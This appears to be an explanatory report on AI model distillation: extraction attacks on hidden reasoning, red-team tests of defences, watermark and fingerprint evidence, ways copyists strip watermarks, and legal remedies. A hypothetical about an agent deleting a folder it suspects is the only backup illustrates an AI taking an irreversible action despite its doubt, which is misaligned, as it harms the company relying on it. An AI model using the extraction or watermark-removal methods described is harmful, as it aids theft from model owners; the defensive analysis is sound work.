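Anthropic reported in October that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted from its service was "10 to 100 times lower" than before, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). This is the same as the 90 to 99% reduction in harvested data. Distillers may still be collecting many ordinary answers, which are also useful for training.

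The count comes from real campaigns, but it includes only those that Anthropic recognises. Suppose distillers used to extract a billion tokens a month, all of which Anthropic detected. If they now extract 50 million tokens that Anthropic detects and 200 million that it doesn't, the measured reduction is 95% and the true one is 75%. Anthropic calls the evidence early. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said the system is about as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to make biological weapons, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts.

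OpenAI instead tested its defences in the laboratory. It had six AI models attack its own models. The attackers adapted their approach to the responses they received, and had only the information an outside customer would have. The table shows their average success rates.

| What the attackers tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, new defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
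| Reasoning from the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Success fell by a factor of 270 against earlier reasoning and 25 against current reasoning. This fits the design, because tying traces to their conversation only helps with earlier reasoning. Both the model and the defences changed between the two columns, so the test can't show how much each defence contributed. OpenAI has begun to add some of the new defences to GPT-6 Astra. Testing that model again would separate the effect of the defences from that of the new model.

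A low success rate also makes each trace more expensive if the provider charges for failed attempts, as Anthropic does for requests it blocks. At a success rate of 22.9%, a copyist needs about 4.4 attempts per trace, and at 0.9%, about 111. If each attempt costs 25 cents, the price of a trace rises from about $1.10 to $28, and the price of 100,000 traces rises from about $110,000 to $2.8 million.

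This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. A copyist who finds a method that usually works can repeat it until the provider notices, and human attackers may find methods that the six models missed. OpenAI advises other developers to record successful attacks and try them again after every update. Providers still need to detect campaigns, because even at a 0.9% success rate, a million attempts would produce 9,000 traces.

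### What honest customers lose

The new checks mean that many developers have to change their software. In a long task, a program often shortens the conversation by replacing old messages with a summary, cutting long search results or removing tools it no longer needs. Any of these edits can now make the later traces unusable. The model then has to repeat its reasoning, so the customer pays for more tokens and waits longer, and the answer may be worse. Both companies offer their own tools for shortening a conversation without losing all the reasoning. Anthropic also points out that its service can reuse earlier computation more often if the conversation doesn't change, which makes requests cheaper and faster.

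Encrypted reasoning also makes it more awkward to remove a secret from a conversation. If a customer deletes a password from an old message, Anthropic tells them to also delete every reasoning trace after the password's first appearance, because those traces may contain it. The customer can't read the traces to check, and the model has to continue without them.

Some honest requests also get blocked. Anthropic puts the share below 0.1%, while OpenAI's November report gives no figure. A single blocked request is a nuisance to someone chatting with an assistant, but an agent may need hundreds of requests to finish one task. If it needs 200 and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being blocked, the chance of at least one interruption is

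1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

In practice, false alarms are probably less evenly spread. Someone who often asks a model to explain its work may get many, and most customers may get none. Anthropic acknowledged that charging for blocked requests is a drawback. The charges discourage copyists from trying repeatedly, but honest customers also pay for answers they never receive. The provider could refund customers whose requests a later review finds legitimate, which would cost it very little at this error rate.

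The hardest loss to repair is the customer's view of how an agent reached its result. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need them to supervise complex automated work. If a model writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer, 90% of the charge for its output is for text the customer can't read. O'Shei admits that the reasoning isn't always reliable but says it often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* likewise criticises summaries for depriving users of information in the reasoning.

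Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a server. The agent notes in its trace that a folder might be the only backup, decides this is unlikely, and issues a command to delete it. If the company gets only a summary of the trace, it might read just that the agent reviewed the folders and removed those that weren't needed. The company's software still receives the delete command and can require a person to approve it, but that person doesn't see the doubt that would have made them refuse.

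The provider can read the full trace and could warn the customer about such doubts, though it knows less than the customer about which folders matter. It could also give full traces to verified companies that promise not to train on them. OpenAI's experiment is a reason for caution, because its student model became better at exploiting software flaws by training on records of programming and defensive work. A company that stored many full traces from legitimate work would hold the material for training a copy of the model, and a thief could steal the traces without querying the provider.

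## Proving that another model is a copy

If someone copies a model despite the other defences, the owner can still try to stop them from using or selling the copy. The owner needs evidence that the other model is a copy, and a legal claim that the evidence supports. Similar answers are weak evidence, because any two models that can multiply will agree that 17 × 23 is 391.

To show that another model is a copy, the owner looks for similarities that an independently developed model would be unlikely to have. A watermark is a statistical pattern that the owner puts into a model or its answers, hoping that a copy will inherit it. A fingerprint is a set of features the model already has, such as unusual mistakes, which the owner compares with those of the suspected copy. Lederer and colleagues instead use "fingerprint" to mean a separate mark in each customer's copy.

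### Counting favoured words

A language model often has several equally good choices for the next word. A simple watermark uses a secret key and the last few words to choose a favoured half of the vocabulary, then makes those words slightly more likely. The favoured half changes at each position, so a reader notices nothing. Someone with the key can count the favoured words, which should make up about half of a text written without the key, by chance.

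Suppose 52% of the words in a text are favoured. The strength of this evidence depends on the length of the text.

| Words counted | Favoured words | Chance of at least this many without the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 520 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 5,200 | 0.003% |

In the last row, chance alone would give an average of 5,000 favoured words with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50, so 5,200 is four standard deviations above the average. The calculation treats each word as independent evidence, so the tester should count a repeated phrase only once.

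Claude models released since August 2026 write watermarked text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the method is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A model normally uses a random number to choose between suitable words, such as "overcast" and "grey" after "The weather today was cold and". With the watermark, a key and the preceding words determine that choice. Anthropic found no effect on quality, and the method adds almost no computation. It works poorly on short texts. Because a different word might break a program, it also leaves fewer traces in code, which is among the things that copyists most want.

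A student model can inherit the watermark's pattern because its training data repeatedly contains the same choice after the same words. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that three different watermarks passed reliably from a teacher's reasoning traces to a student, in a test that needs access to the student's weights. Someone who offers a copy only through an interface won't provide that access.

### Testing a suspect through its answers

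Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a test at Meta that needs only the suspect's text. It works as follows:

1. The tester collects about a million tokens of the suspect's answers to 1,900 questions.
2. The tester calculates how the weights of a small, unrelated model would have to change to make those answers more likely.
3. The tester does the same with text that the original model wrote using the real key, and with text it wrote using 999 decoy keys that it never used for customers.
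4. The tester removes the changes that unwatermarked models also produce, because all answers to mathematics questions have a lot in common.
5. The tester ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their changes match the suspect's.

If the suspect has no connection with the real key, that key is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking. The false-alarm probability is therefore

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / 1,000.

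If no decoy does as well as the real key, p is 0.1%. If four do, it is 0.5%.

Chang and colleagues made 1,200 copies by training 24 types of student model on mathematics answers from a teacher model with 14 billion weights. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, their test caught 79% of the copies when the watermark depended on one preceding token, and 45% when it depended on three. An older test that counts favoured tokens caught 29% and 1.3% respectively. Sequences of three tokens recur less often than single tokens, so a student has fewer chances to learn the watermark's pattern. Most of the undetected copies had also learned little mathematics.

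The new test's success depends heavily on the subject of the questions. The next table shows how many of 100 copies it caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%. All 100 were trained on OpenR1-Math, a collection of mathematics problems.

| Questions in the test | One preceding token | Three preceding tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math | 100% | 83% |
| MATH, another set of problems | 74% | 38% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 14% | 10% |
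| Programming | 5% | 4% |
| Ordinary conversation | 1% | 1% |

The result in the last row is no better than chance. An owner therefore has to guess what the copyist asked about, though query records from suspicious accounts would help.

### Removing the mark

Mixing the watermarked answers with other training data is a simple way to hide the watermark. Chang and colleagues' test did no better than chance when at most 10% of the training examples were watermarked, but it detected more than 90% of copies when three quarters were. A developer that combines answers from several companies' models may therefore escape every company's test.

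Further training can also hide the watermark. After the copies trained on ordinary reasoning examples, the test caught only 3% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5%, even with the watermark that was easiest to detect. This training also raised their scores on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, by almost 5 points. Reinforcement learning and mild compression did not hide the watermark.

However, the mark was still in the weights. When given the weights and the answers used for training, the older kind of test detected 92% of the same copies. An owner might sometimes have both, because several of the accused Chinese companies publish their models' weights, and the owner can keep the answers it sent to suspicious accounts.

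A copyist can also paraphrase the answers before training on them. *Asking Back* (2026) describes recent work in which paraphrasing removed word-level watermarks but preserved the knowledge. It proposes marking how the model behaves in conversation instead. Between 45% and 89% of that behaviour passed to students, depending on the model family. Ma and colleagues put a chosen piece of text into 10% of their rewritten reasoning traces. Students still showed the mark after the team filtered or paraphrased the traces, and harsher treatment spoiled the reasoning. As with their other defence, though, they tested the mark against only a small paraphrasing program.

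Some copyists use the original model only to grade the student's attempts, so they collect no text to paraphrase. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that a mark can still pass to the student if the grades favour certain forms of answer and ways of solving problems. Ordinary further training weakened this mark but left it detectable, and deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more.

### What a positive result means

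As with flagged accounts, some flagged models will not be copies, even if the false-alarm rate is only 0.1%. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models on the market are copies, and the test catches 45% of them. On average, it will flag four or five copies and one model that isn't a copy. Anyone who tests many models therefore needs other reasons to suspect the ones the test flags.

A genuine match also doesn't show how the suspect's developer got the text. Watermarked answers appear on public websites, and grey-market resellers sell records of conversations. Because the test is weak at low concentrations, a company that collected only a few such texts from the web has some protection, but one that unknowingly bought a large set of them does not. Claude's watermark contains no information about the customer, so it can't identify the account that received an answer. To connect the suspect model to a particular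 act of copying, the owner also needs account records.

### CREDIT: a certificate for fingerprints

Fingerprinting methods usually compare a suspect with examples of copies and independent models, and their designers rarely prove how often they will be wrong. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CREDIT*, offer such a proof. They compare embeddings, the lists of numbers a network computes from an input before it gives an answer. The owner adds random noise with standard deviation σ to its own model's embeddings and measures how much information the result shares with the suspect's embeddings. For n test inputs, this can be at most

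β = n · Δ² / (2σ²),

where Δ is the largest possible distance between the original embeddings of two inputs. If Δ is 1 and σ is 0.5, the limit is 2 units of information per input.

The limit is the same for copies and independent models, so it can't separate them. The owner therefore sets a lower threshold,

τ = β · [1 − ρ · exp(−Qβ / (η · d · |V|))],

and declares the suspect a copy if it shares more information than that. Q is the number of queries the copyist sent, d is the length of an embedding, |V| is the number of test inputs, and ρ and η are constants between 0 and 1. If β is 2 and ρ is 0.5, the threshold rises from 1 towards 2 as the number of queries grows, because a copy made with more queries should resemble the original more closely.

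The certificate consists of limits on the two kinds of error:

chance of missing a copy ≤ exp(−2|V| · (I − τ)² / C²)

chance of a false alarm ≤ exp(−2|V| · τ² / C²).

I is the information that a real copy shares with the original, and C limits how much one test input can change the measurement. With 1,000 test inputs, C = 10 and τ = 1, the probability of a false alarm is at most e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion.

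This form of the false-alarm limit, from the paper's appendix, seems to assume that independent models share no information on average. That is unlikely for two good classifiers of cats and dogs, since both sets of embeddings reveal which animal is in the photograph. If an independent model shares 0.8 units, only the remaining gap of 0.2 protects it from a false alarm, and the corrected limit is e^(−0.8), or 45%. The owner also needs to know how many queries the copyist sent and how much information a real copy would share, but can usually only estimate both.

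Shen and colleagues tested four kinds of image classifier on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs, and four kinds of network on small graphs representing enzymes and other proteins. The noise reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points on photographs and by 2 to 4 points on enzymes, while some protein classifiers improved slightly. The check took about 22 seconds, compared with 73 to 189 seconds for older methods.

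The CIFAR-10 experiment used copies made by distillation and measured how often a copy scored higher than an independent model. With CREDIT, the copy scored higher in every comparison. With four older methods, it did so in 41% to 80% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. But the older methods' percentages are all close to multiples of 1/162, which suggests that each test involved only about nine copies and nine independent models. A method that wrongly flags 20% of independent models would still clear all nine 13% of the time. Ranking every copy above every independent model also doesn't show that the calculated threshold falls between the two groups' scores. The error rates reported for different amounts of noise were calculated from the formulas, not by counting wrong verdicts.

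Shen and colleagues did not test their method on language models. It also needs the suspect model's embeddings, which an ordinary interface doesn't return. An owner could use it on a model with published weights, or perhaps after a court ordered the other side to provide access.

### False claims of ownership

A thief can use the same tools to claim somebody else's model. Lederer and colleagues describe thieves who find an unprotected watermark and present it as their own, or who overwrite the owner's mark. A thief who adds a second mark without removing the first makes the model appear to belong to both parties.

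If a thief adds a second watermark to a stolen model and claims to own it, the owner can settle the dispute by having published a hash of the original watermark key, with a reliable date, before releasing the model. The hash reveals nothing useful about the key, but a court can later check that the key matches the hash. The thief has no equally early record. The owner's original model should also lack the thief's watermark, while the thief's copy contains both.

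An accuser can cheat too. If someone tests an innocent model with 1,000 different keys, the chance that at least one passes at the 0.1% level is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

Publishing the hash in advance prevents this, because it commits the accuser to one key. For a fingerprint, the accuser should likewise commit to the test questions in advance; otherwise they could pick questions on which the two models happen to agree. A neutral expert should run the final test, because if the owner revealed the key publicly, copyists could use it to remove the mark, and anyone could forge the mark.

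### Trade secrets and reverse engineering

Companies are turning to trade secret suits because they have few other forms of intellectual property protection for AI, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. In the United States, a trade secret is information that has value because others don't know it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* explains that a company loses protection if it doesn't take reasonable measures to keep the secret, and that it must prove the other side used improper means to get it. Federal law does not count reverse engineering as improper, as the law firm Beck Reed Riden notes in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive has similar rules.

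This law fits stolen weights well, because the provider never gives them to customers, and bribing an employee or breaking into a server is plainly improper. Distillation is a harder case, because the copyist takes only answers that the provider sells. Jenkins (2026) argues in *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude* that such outputs are hardly secret under the EU directive.

Lawyers who think a trade secret claim could succeed say the secret is the model's skill. The Mondaq version of the Beck Reed Riden article points out that someone who buys a machine and takes it apart owns it, whereas the owner of a hosted model has chosen not to hand it over. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* argues that customers who knowingly break an agreed ban on distillation lose the right to reverse engineer, and that getting around technical controls makes the copying improper.

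The argument about controls seems stronger. If breaking any contract term were enough to make copying improper, a seller could remove the freedom to reverse engineer by adding a sentence to its terms. The EU directive's introduction lets contracts restrict reverse engineering, but also lets the law limit such contracts. Using a false identity is different because US law explicitly lists misrepresentation among improper means. Even then, the owner has to show that what the copyist obtained was secret.

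Courts have not settled whether distillation is illegal. Sarah Tishler, a trade secret lawyer, said in June 2026 that it was "not clear", according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. The Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law discussed a relevant case, OpenEvidence's suit against Pathway in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence's medical chatbot allows the public two questions a week and gives unlimited access only to people who provide a medical licence number and confirm that they are professionals. The institute thought the trade secret claim would look strong at first, but asked how hard such a model really is to reverse engineer.

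On June 15, 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI without permission to file an amended complaint. Law360 reports in *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information. The suit concerned former employees, not distillation. A model owner could still face the same problem if it can show that anonymous accounts collected its model's answers but can't connect those accounts to the company it is suing.

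### How the technical defences support a claim

The defences described so far can help an owner in court even if they failed to prevent the copying.

| Defence | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|
| Encrypted weights, sealed hardware or keys built into the model | The owner took reasonable measures to protect the weights |
| Hidden and encrypted reasoning traces | The traces were secret and not part of what customers bought |
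| Identity and region checks | The copyist gained access by deception |
| Account records | Who collected which answers |
| Watermark | The other model learned from marked answers |

A provider probably has its strongest claim against someone who extracted hidden reasoning, as in the July 2026 campaign against OpenAI. Doing so looks much more like breaking into a locked room than studying a purchased product. A provider that shows every customer the full reasoning trace could hardly make the same claim.

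Encrypting the weights helps less against someone who trains a copy on the model's ordinary answers. Encryption helps show that the weights were secret, but this person never obtained them. Altering answers to hinder training might help show that the owner objected to copying, but it doesn't make the answers secret.

### Copyright and contracts

Copyright protects how a person expresses something, not what a machine does. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) applies this distinction to distillation, citing American cases in which Sega and Sony tried to stop companies from reverse engineering their games consoles. A student model that learns to solve the same problems but words its answers differently mainly copies what the original model does.

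Copyright may not protect a model's answers. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that a prompt alone generally isn't enough human contribution to earn copyright in the output, according to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*. It's also unclear whether copyright protects weights, because a training program sets them automatically, but people choose the data and design the program. Even if it does, it would help mainly against someone who copied the file, since a distilled model has different weights.

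The remaining option is contract law, where Karim expects the main disputes to be. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the campaigns it disclosed in February violated its terms of service. For a contract claim, the provider must prove that the customer agreed to the terms and broke them, but not that the answers were secret or original.

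A contract binds only those who accept it. If a reseller opens the account and sells the conversations to a model developer, the provider has no contract with the developer. A watermark could show that the developer trained on the answers without showing that it had promised not to. An American provider would also have to enforce a judgment against a company that may have all its staff and property in China. If the developer has published the copy's weights, a court order cannot recall the files that others have downloaded.

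### Government measures

Governments can act without the contract, and sometimes without the public evidence, that a private suit needs. *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House's science and technology office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, on April 23, 2026, accusing mainly Chinese groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". Johnson (2026) reports in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that a senior White House official said in July that Moonshot had secretly distilled Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model. The three security agencies' advisory followed in September. None of these documents creates a new offence.

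The main bill is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, introduced in the House of Representatives on April 15. It would require the government to assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0, according to *AI Distillation Attacks* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, later offered it to the House Rules Committee as an amendment to a larger bill. The bill had apparently not passed by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

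In August, a bipartisan group of senators introduced the BLADE Act to deter foreign actors from extracting American models' capabilities, as Senator Bill Hagerty's office announced (2026). In October, members of both parties proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on countering distillation attacks, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

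IAPS recommends that the US government consider adding distillers to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, and sanctioning them under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. The act covers significant theft of trade secrets, so using it raises the same question of what the secret is. Export restrictions don't require identifying a trade secret and could hurt a company that needs American chips, but they don't compensate the model's owner.

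Sanctions also make false accusations more harmful. A company on a public list could lose suppliers because a watermark test with a small error rate wrongly flagged its model, or because it bought a dataset without knowing the data's origin. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports action against large-scale copying but wants changes to the House bill so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. Like people copying a model, researchers send models thousands of systematic queries and sometimes train small models on the answers.

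Since August 2, the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content, which is why Anthropic introduced its watermark. The rule is meant to help people recognise machine-written text, and Anthropic says that the mark "doesn’t say anything about ownership or authorship". A model's owner can use the mark to look for copies of its model, but a match gives it no new legal claim against the company that made them.
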